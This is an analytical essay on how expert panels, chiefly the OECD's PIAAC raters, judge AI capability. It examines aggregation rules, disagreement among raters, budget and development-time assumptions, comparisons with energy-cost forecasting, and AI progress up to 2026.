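In 2021 the OECD asked experts, "How confident are you that AI technology can carry out this task?" They answered on a five-step scale from 0% (a clear no) to 100% (a clear yes), with "Maybe" at the 50% mark, or chose "Don't know". An expert who leaned towards yes could now choose 75%. The OECD still wasn't sure that all such experts did, so it calculated one version of its results with each "Maybe" counted as half a yes.

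The scale mixes an opinion about AI with the expert's confidence in that opinion. One expert may choose 50% because she has never worked on charts. Another may know the research thoroughly and choose 50% because the evidence is evenly balanced. Only the second answer is a finding about AI. "Don't know" would suit the first expert better, but she doesn't have to choose it, and the OECD counted 50% and "Don't know" answers together when it measured uncertainty. The larger science group used a continuous scale from 0% to 100%, which allows finer answers but has the same problem.

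Uncertain answers ("Maybe" and "Don't know") made up 20% of the literacy ratings, and only 11 of the 57 literacy questions received neither. The share for numeracy was lower, at 12%, even though the experts disagreed more about that test. The easiest numeracy questions drew a larger share of uncertain answers than the hardest, at 17% against 8%. In literacy, the experts were least uncertain about the easiest questions.

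### One item, three rules

Suppose 11 experts rate one test item. Three answer 100%, three answer 75%, one answers 50%, one answers 25% and three answer 0%. The OECD's reports contain three main ways to combine such answers.

Under a **simple majority**, the OECD counts ratings of 75% and 100% as yes and ratings of 0% and 25% as no, and leaves out "Maybe" and "Don't know". The item gets six yeses and four noes, so it counts as something AI can do.

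A two-thirds majority of the ten remaining votes is seven. The item received only six, so it has no result and drops out of the analysis.

The **mean** uses all the percentages as they stand:

$$\frac{3\times100 + 3\times75 + 1\times50 + 1\times25 + 3\times0}{11} = \frac{600}{11} \approx 55\%$$

If a whole test consisted of items like this one, AI would get a perfect score under a simple majority rule. A two-thirds majority rule would exclude every item, leaving nothing to score. The experts' mean confidence in AI would be 55%.

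The OECD also calculated majorities giving hesitant answers less weight, counting a 75% as three-quarters of a yes and a 25% as three-quarters of a no. The example item then has 3 + 3 × 0.75 = 5.25 yes votes out of ten, barely more than half. If one expert lowered a 100% rating to 75%, the total would be exactly 5 and the item would have no majority. This weighting reduced the number of numeracy questions with a simple majority from 53 to 42.

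For its PIAAC results, the OECD preferred the simple majority. It argues that the share of questions AI can answer is easy to understand and comparable with human scores, whereas a mean shows only how confident the experts are. AI and human scores are less comparable than this suggests. An adult's score is about the share of questions they get right, while an AI score of 80% means that more experts voted yes than no on 80% of the questions with a majority, and some of those votes may have been very close.

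The mean has a better claim to be an expected test score, on one condition. If an expert's percentages are well calibrated, so that AI succeeds on about three-quarters of the items that she rates at 75%, the expected score on a test of $N$ items is the average of the probabilities $p_i$ for the individual items:

$$E[\text{score}] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

This holds even if success on one item makes success on another more likely. Nobody had checked how well calibrated these experts were on such questions, and with only five percentages to choose from, they could hardly be precise. The OECD used the mean for the science questions, where it wanted the figure to reflect every expert's opinion.

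A stricter majority rule can give a less cautious result. Among the hardest literacy questions, at Level 4 and above, the experts reached a simple majority on ten and judged that AI could answer 70% of them. Requiring a two-thirds majority left seven questions and raised that share to 86%, because the simple majority had judged AI unable to answer two of the three questions removed.

### The ratings for 2016 and 2021

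The literacy ratings rose sharply in five years. The figures in this table come from the OECD and use the simple majority.

| Literacy questions that AI could answer | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 71% | 93% |
| Level 3 | 48% | 68% |
| Level 4 and above | 20% | 70% |
| Whole test, all 11 experts | 55% | 80% |
| Whole test, the six who rated in both years | 48% | 85% |

Elliott's original report on the pilot gives different figures for 2016 because he averaged the ratings. The OECD recalculated the 2016 figures by majority to compare the two years.

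Five of the 11 experts changed between the rounds, so a more optimistic group could have produced a rise without any progress in AI. But the ratings of the six who took part both times rose even more. The newcomers weren't especially optimistic either. Two of them gave the highest literacy ratings in 2021, two gave the lowest and one was in the middle. Combining the ratings in other ways has little effect on the results. According to the OECD, the overall literacy score for 2021 is 80% by simple majority, 81% with weights for confidence and 83% if "Maybe" also counts as half a yes.

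The statistical evidence for the rise is weaker than the OECD's wording suggests. The OECD calls the increase in the experts' average ratings significant, with a p-value of 0.08 for the two full groups and 0.05 for the six returning experts. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed. These values come from one-sided tests, which test only for a rise. Two-sided tests would give about 0.15 and 0.10, which researchers don't usually call significant. With only six or 11 experts, stronger evidence would be hard to get. The main reason to believe in the rise is that it fits progress in the field, where large language models arrived in 2018 and quickly improved on the standard tests of reading.

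By simple majority, the numeracy score for the whole test instead fell by 14 points, to 66%, and the score on the hardest questions fell by 35 points. AI had not become worse at arithmetic, and the OECD calls the decline implausible. The 2021 figure combines the ratings of the 11 experts with those of the four specialists who joined in 2022, and many of its majorities depend on a single vote. On the harder questions, the mean fell less than the majority score.

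The six returning experts' ratings show how much the result depends on how they are combined. By majority vote, their ratings for Level 3 numeracy questions rose sharply, from 54% to 93%. The mean of their averages for the whole test rose only from 58% to 67%, largely because Vasile Rus's very low ratings pull it down. Under majority voting he has only one vote of six, and three of the others averaged at least 95%, so they needed only one more yes to outvote him.

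### How a split panel shows in the data

Of the 15 experts who rated numeracy in 2021 and 2022, five gave ratings that averaged between 0% and 20%, and four gave ratings that averaged between 80% and 100%. The OECD shows how much they disagreed on individual questions.

| | Literacy | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 11 | 15 |
| Questions | 57 | 56 |
| Questions with a simple majority | 54 | 53 |
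| Questions with a two-thirds majority | 48 | 18 |
| Questions with a two-thirds majority, weighted for confidence | 30 | 3 |
| Average size of the majority | 78% | 62% |

A simple majority settled 53 of the 56 numeracy questions, but this doesn't show that the experts agreed, because any vote that isn't tied produces a majority, however divided the group is. Only 18 of the questions met the two-thirds rule, which is a much better test of agreement.

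The average size of the majority can also mislead unless it is compared with chance. Leaving out the uncertain answers, about 13 experts voted on a typical numeracy question, and the majority averaged 62% of the votes. If 13 people voted by tossing coins, the majority would average 61%. In literacy, about nine experts voted on a typical question, and the majority averaged 78%, compared with 64% for coin tosses. Baret and colleagues report that kappa, a statistic that corrects agreement for chance, was generally low across the OECD's studies.

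The numeracy experts disagreed much more about the test as a whole than about which of its questions were hard. Each expert was fairly consistent, so their averages over the whole test were far apart. In 2021 the standard deviation of those averages was 35 points. If 11 people had answered all 56 questions at random, their averages would all have been close to 50%, with a standard deviation of about 7 points. The largest possible standard deviation is about 50 points, when half the group says yes to everything and the other half says no.

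For comparison, the standard deviation for numeracy was 22 points in 2016 and 24 among the four specialists. In the 2016 pilot, about half of the numeracy questions received three or more uncertain answers, but the majority averaged 74% on the rest. Five years later the experts were more certain but agreed less. The OECD attributes this to differing interpretations of the task, but also suggests that there was more research to disagree about. In 2016 few people had tried language models on mathematics, so the experts were all relying on the same small amount of evidence.

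None of this is visible in a mean. The example item above has a mean of 55%, although only one of the 11 experts gave an answer close to that. An item on which nine experts answer 50% and two answer 75% has the same mean (600/11, or about 55%).

| | Divided experts | Unsure experts |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 100% ×3, 75% ×3, 50% ×1, 25% ×1, 0% ×3 | 75% ×2, 50% ×9 |
| Mean | 55% | 55% |
| Standard deviation | about 40 points | about 10 points |
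| Vote | 6 to 4 for yes | 2 to 0 for yes |
| Two-thirds majority | No | Yes |

A policymaker should react differently to these two items. The divided experts may know different things or have different systems in mind, so it is worth asking them why they disagree. The unsure experts need better evidence, and discussing the item with each other may not help much.

The majority rule handles unsure experts badly, because it discards the nine who said "Maybe" and counts the two remaining answers as a unanimous yes. The OECD checked for this problem by recalculating its results without the questions that had three or more uncertain answers. The scores stayed roughly the same, so this kind of uncertainty probably didn't distort the totals much. The check couldn't address the larger problem in numeracy, which was disagreement among experts who were mostly sure of their answers.

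Organisers can avoid much of the trouble by publishing the whole distribution of ratings alongside any single score, as the OECD did in its charts. They can also publish more than one estimate. Baret and colleagues accept that a group with distinct schools of thought may need two or three, and the numeracy panel is an obvious candidate. Ministries would have learned more from an estimate below 20% from five experts and another above 80% from four, each with a description of the system those experts had in mind, than from a score of 66%, which few of the experts would have recognised as their own view.

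## How the size of the budget changes the answer

*Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* reports that the OECD's experts disagreed in 2021 about whether a bigger budget would help AI master the literacy test. The optimists thought a team could succeed if the limit rose from USD 1 million to more than USD 10 million. The pessimists argued that the budget was not the obstacle, because a general system for literacy tasks would need major advances in language processing.

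More money could have raised the literacy score by at most 20 points, because the experts judged by majority vote that AI could already answer 80% of the literacy questions within the original limits. Numeracy had more room for improvement, and the experts attributed more of the shortfall there to a lack of money. They considered the numeracy tasks no harder for AI than the literacy ones, but expected current systems to do worse on them because so few people had taken an interest or invested in solving them.

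### What more money would buy

The optimists planned to handle the bar-chart item by training a system on many similar charts. Some invented figures show how this plan could lead to a budget above USD 10 million. Suppose a team needs 100,000 labelled charts at USD 2 each, two engineers at USD 200,000 each and USD 200,000 of computing. The chart reader then costs USD 800,000. If the literacy test contains 15 formats that each need a project of this size, the team can cover them all for USD 12 million by repeating a known procedure, without having to discover anything.

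The pessimists had in mind a single general system, which nobody could build just by labelling more charts. On this item they said the necessary breakthroughs would cost far more than the budget, while in the wider discussion they said money was not the real challenge. These are different claims, because a breakthrough too expensive for USD 1 million might be affordable for USD 1 billion. The difference hardly matters under the OECD's rules, because the team may use only current techniques and so can't spend its budget, however large, on inventing better ones.

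An expert's probability of success with a budget $B$ therefore has two parts:

$$P(\text{success}\mid B) = q \times F(B)$$

Here $q$ is the probability that current techniques can do the task with an unlimited budget, and $F(B)$ is the probability that, if they can, the project costs no more than $B$.

Suppose an expert is 95% sure that current techniques are enough to build a set of narrow systems covering every format in the literacy test. She expects some of the work on one format to be reusable for others, so her best guess is that the set would cost USD 4 million, with about a two-thirds chance that the true cost is within a factor of three of that. She thinks there is only an 8% chance that current techniques can produce one general reader. To keep the comparison simple, assume that her cost estimate for a general reader, if one is possible, is the same and equally uncertain.

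| Budget | Narrow systems for every format | One general reader |
|---|---|---|
| USD 1 million | 11% | 1% |
| USD 10 million | 75% | 6% |
| USD 100 million | 95% | 8% |

The probability for the narrow systems rises steeply as the budget grows to USD 10 million, then levels off at about 95%, while the probability for the general reader stays low throughout. Going from USD 1 million to USD 10 million multiplies both probabilities by about seven, but the general reader starts so low that it remains unlikely. A lack of ideas holds it back, rather than the lack of money that limits the narrow systems.

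An expert's forecast at a single budget doesn't show why she doubts success. She might give the narrow systems 11% at USD 1 million because she thinks they would cost too much, while a colleague gives the same 11% because he thinks current techniques probably can't do the job. At USD 10 million, she would say 75% and he would still say 11%. The organisers could also ask each of them what budget would make success 50% likely. She would say about USD 4.3 million, and he would say that no budget is enough.

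### The 2022 numeracy round

The OECD's second numeracy round replaced the USD 1 million budget with a major commercial AI project, which experts had proposed as closer to real practice. The OECD also changed the other instructions and the panel, so differences between the two rounds can't be attributed to the larger budget alone. Nine months had also passed since the first round, during which Google produced Minerva, a language model trained further on quantitative problems.

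The four specialists' majority-vote score was 12 points lower than the original group's on Level 2 questions and somewhat higher at the other levels. The OECD concludes that neither the new instructions nor the new expertise substantially affected the group's ratings. This doesn't follow, because a larger budget and nine months of progress could have raised the ratings while the specialists' stricter judgement lowered them.

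The groups were also too small to reveal anything but a huge effect. The 15 experts' average numeracy ratings ranged across the entire scale. Assume, for a rough calculation, that the averages within each group had a standard deviation of 30 points. The difference between the means of a group of 11 and a group of four would then have a standard error of

$$30\sqrt{\frac{1}{11}+\frac{1}{4}} \approx 18 \text{ points.}$$

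The bigger budget could have raised every expert's confidence by 20 points without anyone being able to detect it, because the OECD didn't ask the same experts about the same items at the same time under two different budgets. The OECD's 2022 occupational tasks had no spending cap, but they don't isolate the effect either because they were different tasks.

### With and without USD 100 billion a year

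The closest thing to a direct comparison dates from 2009. Goertzel and colleagues asked their 21 conference attendees to date four milestones, with and without USD 100 billion a year for research on artificial general intelligence:

- holding a conversation well enough to pass as human (the Turing test)
- solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, who is eight or nine years old
- doing Nobel-quality science
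- going beyond the human level.

The team adapted its questionnaire from earlier expert elicitations, particularly one on how airborne particles affect the climate (Baum, 2010, *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page*). Respondents gave a best guess for each milestone and dates for several levels of confidence.

According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would pass the Turing test by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Extra funding changed the predictions by only a few years, compared with the 55 years between the 10% and 90% dates. Some forms mistakenly listed the extra funding as USD 1 billion, so the result combines answers about two amounts that differ by a factor of 100.

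Many respondents thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated researchers, and that these did not require massive funding. One argued that researchers would have to develop new tools from older ones, which takes time even in a crash programme. Several worried that massive funding would turn scholars towards making money and administration, and one expected it to bring corruption and less tolerance of dissent. Many feared that funders would choose badly. Several recalled well-funded efforts that had followed a single paradigm and failed, including Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, and several recommended modest sums for a variety of groups. In *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) likewise describe the experts as especially sceptical of massive funding for only a few approaches.

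Only some of these reasons apply to a question with a fixed time and budget. The hypothetical team has a defined task and presumably spends its money sensibly, so corruption and badly chosen projects are not relevant, but missing theory and immature tools are. The 2009 respondents could also assume the money would fund new research, which the OECD's rules exclude. If USD 100 billion a year brings a breakthrough forward by only a few years, the pessimists of 2021 had good reason to doubt that USD 10 million would produce one.

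The small effect is weaker evidence about small budgets, because a question about USD 100 billion a year can't show whether money matters more at lower amounts. One respondent to the survey by Goertzel and colleagues wrote on his blog in April 2010 that he took USD 100 billion to mean that money was virtually no obstacle. He thought the right people could develop artificial general intelligence in ten years for well under USD 500 million, but that a government would struggle to identify them. He therefore thought a government programme would need USD 2 to 4 billion. It would start several teams on USD 10 to 30 million each, then give more to those with the best results. For this respondent, money mattered a great deal up to a few billion dollars and probably not much beyond that.

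Goertzel and colleagues consider the scepticism sincere, since these researchers would have benefited most from the money. They may be right, though theorists have other reasons to believe that the field needs theorists more than money. AI Impacts points out that people at such a conference probably expect human-level AI unusually soon. Extra money can save fewer years when someone already expects a milestone soon.

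### Unlimited computing and half the funding

Later surveys covered larger groups and asked about particular things that money buys. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey of people at three AI conferences, with 164 complete responses. Respondents estimated how much AI progress would speed up if all researchers had unlimited computing. Just over half (51.2%) expected the pace to at least double. A doubling, if it applied to a single project, would be like giving the OECD's team two years instead of one, which is a modest gain from unlimited computing.

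AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked machine-learning researchers to estimate how much less progress the field would have made if it had received less of some input.

| Imagined change | Median estimate of progress lost |
|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 25% |
| Half as much funding | 35% |
| Half as much work on training datasets | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
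| Hardware costs fall by a factor of 5 instead of 20 | 60% |

The losses add up to 220%, which is possible because AI needs several inputs at once and a shortage of any one can hold up the rest. Halving the funding reduces progress less than halving the work on datasets, which is odd because funding pays for datasets. Perhaps the respondents assumed that laboratories with less money would cut their least useful work first.

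These answers still imply that money matters. If progress is proportional to a fixed power of funding, a 35% loss of progress when funding halves implies an exponent of about 0.62, so ten times the funding would bring about four times the progress. But extrapolating that far isn't justified. A similar formula for computing would predict unlimited progress from unlimited computing, yet nearly half of the 2018 respondents didn't expect progress even to double. The formula also describes a whole field over a decade, with many teams learning from each other's work, whereas the OECD asked about one team with one year.

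The respondents thought the falling price of hardware had mattered most. In the imagined case, a dollar ends up buying a quarter as much computing, so a project's prospects may depend on prices as well as on the size of its budget. But the medians are rough. When AI Impacts asked the questions again in 2023, it received many more answers of 0% and 100% than it expected, and it suspected some people had misunderstood.

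### Energy costs under several research budgets

Energy researchers have much more experience with this kind of question. They ask experts what a technology will cost in a future year, often 2030, under several levels of public research funding. *Future Costs of Key Low-Carbon Energy Technologies* (Baker, Bosetti and colleagues, 2015) standardised and combined the results of thirteen expert surveys. *Expert Views — and Disagreements — About the Potential of Energy Technology R&D* (Diaz Anadon, Baker and colleagues) draws on surveys by three teams, at Harvard, the University of Massachusetts Amherst and FEEM, an Italian research institute. The surveys covered nuclear and solar power, carbon capture and storage, bioelectricity and biofuels, and the experts expected public research to lower costs. The paper recommends that policymakers combine such estimates with an analysis of the wider economic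 effects before deciding what to fund.

The three teams defined a low budget differently. FEEM used business-as-usual spending, Harvard used 50% to 200% above that, and Amherst used a small investment in a specific technology, chosen without reference to current spending. Medium budgets ranged from 50% above the low ones to a 16-fold increase, and high budgets ranged from 30% above the medium ones to a tenfold increase. Readers can't compare one team's "high" budget with another's without converting both into actual sums. The OECD's phrase "major commercial AI development project" doesn't specify a sum either.

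*The Future Costs of Nuclear Power Using Multiple Expert Elicitations* shows how the choice of experts can distort the apparent effect of money. It uses three surveys from the United States and Europe to estimate how strongly expected costs in 2030 respond to public funding. The estimated response was 25% stronger once the researchers adjusted for differences between the experts, technologies and survey designs. Public-sector experts expected costs 14% higher than academics did, and industry experts 32% higher. If organisers asked academics to assume a low budget and industry experts to assume a high one, they might conclude that research money makes nuclear power more expensive. The OECD ran a similar risk in 2022 when it changed both the budget and the experts.

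*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked earlier forecasts for six energy technologies against their actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from experts and others from simple models that extend past trends, for example by assuming that cost falls by a fixed percentage whenever total production doubles. The models came closer than the experts, but both underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies, probably because policies, social pressures and markets had changed the energy sector. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models did. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that experts' ranges tend to be too narrow, with actual values falling outside them too often.

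AI experts could easily be overconfident, as the energy experts were, but it is less clear that they would underestimate what a given budget can achieve. Policies and markets outside any research budget helped make energy cheaper. A time-and-budget question about current techniques excludes most such outside help, so the energy experts' error is a bigger warning for people who predict when AI will do something than for people who predict what a fixed budget can achieve.

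The effect of a bigger budget is also hard to check against history. Meng and colleagues could look up the costs of 2019, but nobody can observe what those costs would have been with ten times as much research money. Their comparison therefore tests the experts' forecasts, but not their estimates of how much difference a bigger budget would make. Such estimates are easier to test in AI. A government can't run a country's nuclear research twice, but a funder could pay two AI teams to attempt the same small task, one with ten times the other's budget.

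Experts may also be more useful when asked to describe a technology instead of predicting its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's components are and how much customisation they need. Researchers then use data on past technologies to convert these ratings into a rate of cost reduction. For concentrated solar power, onshore wind and photovoltaics, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. Organisers of an AI survey could likewise ask how many labelled examples a project needs and which parts of the task have no working method, then calculate the cost themselves. They would also learn whether the expert thinks the team lacks money or a working method.

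### The same million in different years

Even a perfect judgement about what a budget can achieve goes out of date. Under the optimists' plan in 2021, the team would have trained its own chart reader. Once a general model can read charts, a team can pay to use it and spend the rest of its budget on adaptation effort, such as writing instructions and checking the results on a few hundred examples. Suppose this costs USD 50,000 per format instead of USD 800,000. The team can then cover all 15 formats for USD 750,000 instead of USD 12 million, which is within the OECD's original limit. The cost falls because the model's developer has already paid for most of the work. The lack of earlier investment in numeracy mattered to the experts for the same reason, since a small budget achieves more when it can build on other people's large investments.

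*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites estimates that the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold per year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. Much of this fall comes from cheaper hardware, changes in pricing and training models with more computing so that they cost less to run. One estimate is that developers can cut the computing needed to run a model about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much computing to train it. Better algorithms alone account for a roughly 3.2-fold fall per year, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.8. The optimists of 2021 wanted ten times the budget, so the next question is how long falling prices would take to provide the same gain if the budget stays at USD 1 million.

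| Annual fall in price | Time until USD 1 million buys what USD 10 million did |
|---|---|
| 3.2-fold (better algorithms alone) | about 2 years |
| 9-fold | about 1 year |
| 900-fold | about 4 months |

These times are probably too short for a whole project. The prices are for using a model, and the cost of adapting one may fall at a different rate. The 3.2-fold estimate comes from only two benchmarks and a few open models over a short period. Engineers' salaries also don't fall with the price of computing. If a USD 10 million project spends USD 4 million on salaries, making everything else ten times cheaper reduces the total to USD 4.6 million.

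The models available to the team also improve as developers use more compute to train them. Researchers often combine training compute and algorithmic efficiency into one measure, effective compute. In an example from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, a model trained with twice the compute and with algorithms that need half as much for the same performance has four times the effective compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth of training compute at 4.5 times a year and includes a slower case of 2.5 times a year. Over a decade, the slower rate multiplies training compute by about 10,000 and the faster one by about 3.4 million.

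Slower growth in computing would delay better models by less than these totals suggest. If algorithms improve 3.2-fold a year, effective compute grows a thousandfold in about 31 months when training compute grows at the faster rate, and in about 40 months at the slower one. But progress in algorithms may slow too, since researchers need computing to test their ideas. If algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year while training compute grows 2.5-fold, a thousandfold gain takes about five years.

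AI experts have not been good at judging how long such growth can last. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues showed respondents a chart in which the computing used for notable AI systems doubled every 3.5 months, or grew nearly 11-fold a year. The combined forecast gave this trend a better than 75% chance of continuing for ten years, which would have multiplied computing by about 20 billion. Probably few respondents worked out what that would cost.

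For the invented expert with the two kinds of reader, a tenfold fall in the cost of the project would raise her answer for the narrow systems at USD 1 million from 11% to 75%, but her answer for the general reader only from 1% to 6%. If some company then made a breakthrough that didn't depend on the team's budget, and released a model that made her 90% sure current techniques were enough for a general reader, her answer for the general reader would rise to 71%.

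If a question doesn't name a sum, the budget people imagine may change unnoticed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* asked what one of the best-resourced labs could do, and those labs can spend far more in some years than in others. This wording suits people who want to follow what the largest developers can do. A fixed sum is more useful to an employer with USD 1 million to spend, as long as somebody asks the question again every year or so.

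## How the length of the development period changes the answer

A longer development period helps the imaginary team by giving it more time to work and by giving the rest of the field more time to publish better techniques and release better models. The OECD told experts to assume current techniques, so they were meant to count the extra work but not the extra progress. In a slow-moving field, an expert can ignore the difference. But AI was improving quickly at mathematics in 2022, and the difference divided four specialists who agreed on what the numeracy test required and roughly when AI would pass it.

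### The specialists' dispute of 2022

The four were Pradeep Dasigi, Daniel Hendrycks, Aviv Keren and Rik Koncel-Kedziorski. In September 2022, one gave very low ratings, one gave mostly high ones and two were in the middle. They mainly discussed how fast research on mathematical reasoning had moved since the first group's ratings in December 2021.

The OECD lists the advances behind this discussion. One was MATH, a benchmark Hendrycks had helped create, which became the leading one for mathematical reasoning. Others were Minerva, Codex and Bhaskara, which were language models adapted to quantitative problems. Prominent laboratories were also working on multimodal systems. Not all of these advances were new, since the OECD elsewhere dates MATH to 2021.

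The three specialists with middle to high ratings argued that these advances had brought AI close to solving the test, so an engineering effort would probably succeed in less than a year. The fourth gave low ratings based on the techniques of September 2022, which could not yet solve the test, but he agreed that AI would probably solve it within a year. If the OECD had asked whether a successful system would exist by September 2023, he would presumably have given a high rating too.

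The four experts may have been answering three different questions. The OECD describes the optimists' reasoning in two slightly different ways. In its account of the results, the three expected a year of engineering to finish a job that was nearly done, which an expert can believe without expecting any new technique. In its account of the methodology, some of the experts expected AI's numeracy itself to improve during the preparation period, which counts future progress. The fourth specialist may have been stricter than the instructions, because a rating of AI as it stands leaves out the year of preparation that the question allows.

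The OECD concluded that it should shorten the time frames in its instructions, so that experts who agree in discussion also give similar ratings.

### One question, three readings

The same beliefs can lead to very different answers, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that in December 2021 an expert considers a single system for the whole numeracy test. She thinks there is a 20% chance that a team can build it in a year with techniques that exist on the first day. If those techniques aren't enough, she thinks there is a 50% chance that a sufficient advance will appear during 2022.

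If she assumes frozen techniques, the team may use only what was available on the first day, and she answers 20%. If she assumes moving techniques, the team may adopt whatever appears while it works. Provided that it can use an advance in time, her answer becomes

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6,$$

or 60%. She might also count any system that exists at the end of the year, whoever built it and whatever it cost. Suppose that, if the team fails, there is a 25% chance that a richer laboratory has succeeded. Her answer is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 70%, and the budget in the question no longer limits anything.

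An expert could estimate 20% for one development period and 70% for another without changing her mind about AI. The nearest options on the OECD's five-point scale are 25% and 75%, which its majority rule counts as a no and a yes.

The 60% holds only if the team can switch techniques quickly. A team that needs three months to adopt an advance gains nothing from one that appears in November. If advances arrive at a constant rate, a 50% chance over a year means a 41% chance over the first nine months, which lowers her answer to 52%.

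The next table varies the window, the time the question allows. It assumes that advances and rival systems keep arriving at the same rates and that the team can use an advance immediately. It also keeps the chance with frozen techniques at 20% to isolate the effect of new techniques.

| Window | Frozen techniques | Moving techniques | Any system at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 33% | 37% |
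| 1 year | 20% | 60% | 70% |
| 3 years | 20% | 90% | 96% |

With a three-month window, the answers for frozen and moving techniques are 13 points apart, or identical if the team needs three months to adopt an advance. With a three-year window, they are 70 points apart, and a rating is almost meaningless unless the organisers know whether the expert assumed frozen or moving techniques.

This supports the OECD's advice, but a shorter window would have produced agreement in 2022 mainly by lowering the three higher ratings towards the lowest one. A ministry would then have learned that AI could not yet do the numeracy test, but not that all four specialists expected AI to manage it within a year, which was probably more useful for planning.

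### How far the field moves in a year

The choice of reading matters more when the field moves faster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Among other models, the best score rose by 6 points a year.

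OpenAI released o3-pro on 10 June 2025 with a record score of 147.5. GPT-5 overtook it in August. By 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a score of 162.5, eight newer models had set records, or one every six or seven weeks. A team that started a one-year project with o3-pro on its release day and could not switch models would have missed a 15-point gain. Non-reasoning models gained only 11 points in the nearly two years between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-4.5 (February 2025).

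At the current rate, models would gain about 3.5 points in a three-month window. This is similar to the uncertainty in a single model's score, since Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8. A gain of 6 points used to take a year and now takes about five months, so an organiser who wanted to allow only that much progress would set a window of about five months.

Progress on a particular task can be much more abrupt. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems on which Epoch AI tests models. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier, while Claude Fable 5 scored 88%. Anthropic released the two models less than seven months apart. The field as a whole may have gained less, because another company's model could have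 been ahead of Opus 4.5 at the start. Still, a team that began working on such problems with Opus 4.5 in December 2025 could have spent six months adapting it and then done far better by switching to Fable 5.

An expert who allows for techniques improving during development has to forecast this progress as well as judge the project. That is hard even when the trend is steady. Using data as of 1 September 2026, Epoch AI gives a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176 points for a model that joins the frontier at the end of the year. The width of that interval equals almost nine months of progress at the current rate, even though the forecast is for only four months ahead.

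Limiting the team to existing techniques doesn't settle whether it may switch to a newer model, because a developer can produce a better model by applying old techniques with more data and computing power. Unless the question mentions models, experts will disagree about whether the switch is allowed.

### Judging how long the work takes

In the table, the chance with frozen techniques is 20% for every window, but a shorter window also leaves less time for the work. Experts therefore need to judge how long a project takes, and they may not be able to do that even if they know a great deal about AI.

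The invented expert's 20% might combine a 25% chance that the techniques available on the first day are good enough with an 80% chance that, if they are, the team finishes within a year. Suppose her best guess for the length of the project is a little over seven months, with about a two-thirds chance that the true length is within a factor of 1.8 of that. Even if the techniques are good enough, the chance of finishing in three months is then only about 7%. With frozen techniques, her answers are therefore 2% for three months, 20% for a year and 25% for three years. The short deadline lowers the three-month answer much more than doubt about the techniques does.

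People often underestimate how long their own projects will take, a tendency psychologists call the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses when they would hand them in. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only 29.7% finished by the date they had predicted. The students also estimated how long they would need if everything went as badly as possible, and fewer than half met even that date. These averages exclude four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the true average delay was longer.

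The predictions were still informative, since students who predicted a longer time generally took longer (the correlation was 0.77). An expert could similarly be good at judging which AI projects will take longer while underestimating the time each one takes.

If the invented expert underestimates development time by the same proportion as the students, the project will typically take about 12 months instead of seven. The chance of finishing within a year falls from 80% to about 51%, so her answer should be 13%, not 20%. With a three-year window, the same mistake would change her answer by only about one percentage point. But she would have to be much better at forecasting technical progress if the question allowed techniques to change during the development period.

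*Backward planning* notes that researchers have found underestimation in many kinds of personal, academic and work-related tasks. But an AI panel judges the work of an imaginary team, while a student predicting when a thesis will be finished judges their own. This may reverse the bias, because Buehler and colleagues found that observers overestimated how long other people would take. Observers paid more attention to past experience, while people predicting their own work mostly thought about their plans. However, the OECD's 2022 instructions asked each expert to design a system and then rate it, which may have led the experts to think like people planning their own work. So it is unclear which way a panel would err.

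Software developers have also misjudged how much time AI tools save. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* cites a trial from early 2025 in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The developers expected the tools to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards believed they had saved 20%. The tools made them about 20% slower, according to METR (2026), which ran the trial. Outside experts were also too optimistic about the time saved.

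That slowdown is a poor basis for estimating working speeds in 2026. METR began another experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers, but a growing number declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Their absence probably makes the measured benefit too small, and METR considers the result unreliable.

Some engineering projects now take much less time. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes how an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 AI agents for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop and has windows, permanent file storage and a network driver. An expert judging by how long such projects took in 2021 would have allowed far more time.

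When work goes this fast, a team can spend its whole budget before its deadline. Fable 5.2 costs USD 40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so USD 1 million buys 25 billion tokens, not counting the charge for input. A thousand agents each producing 36 tokens a second would use those up in eight days. A one-year limit hardly matters to such a team unless part of the project can't be sped up, such as waiting for a company to supply its records.

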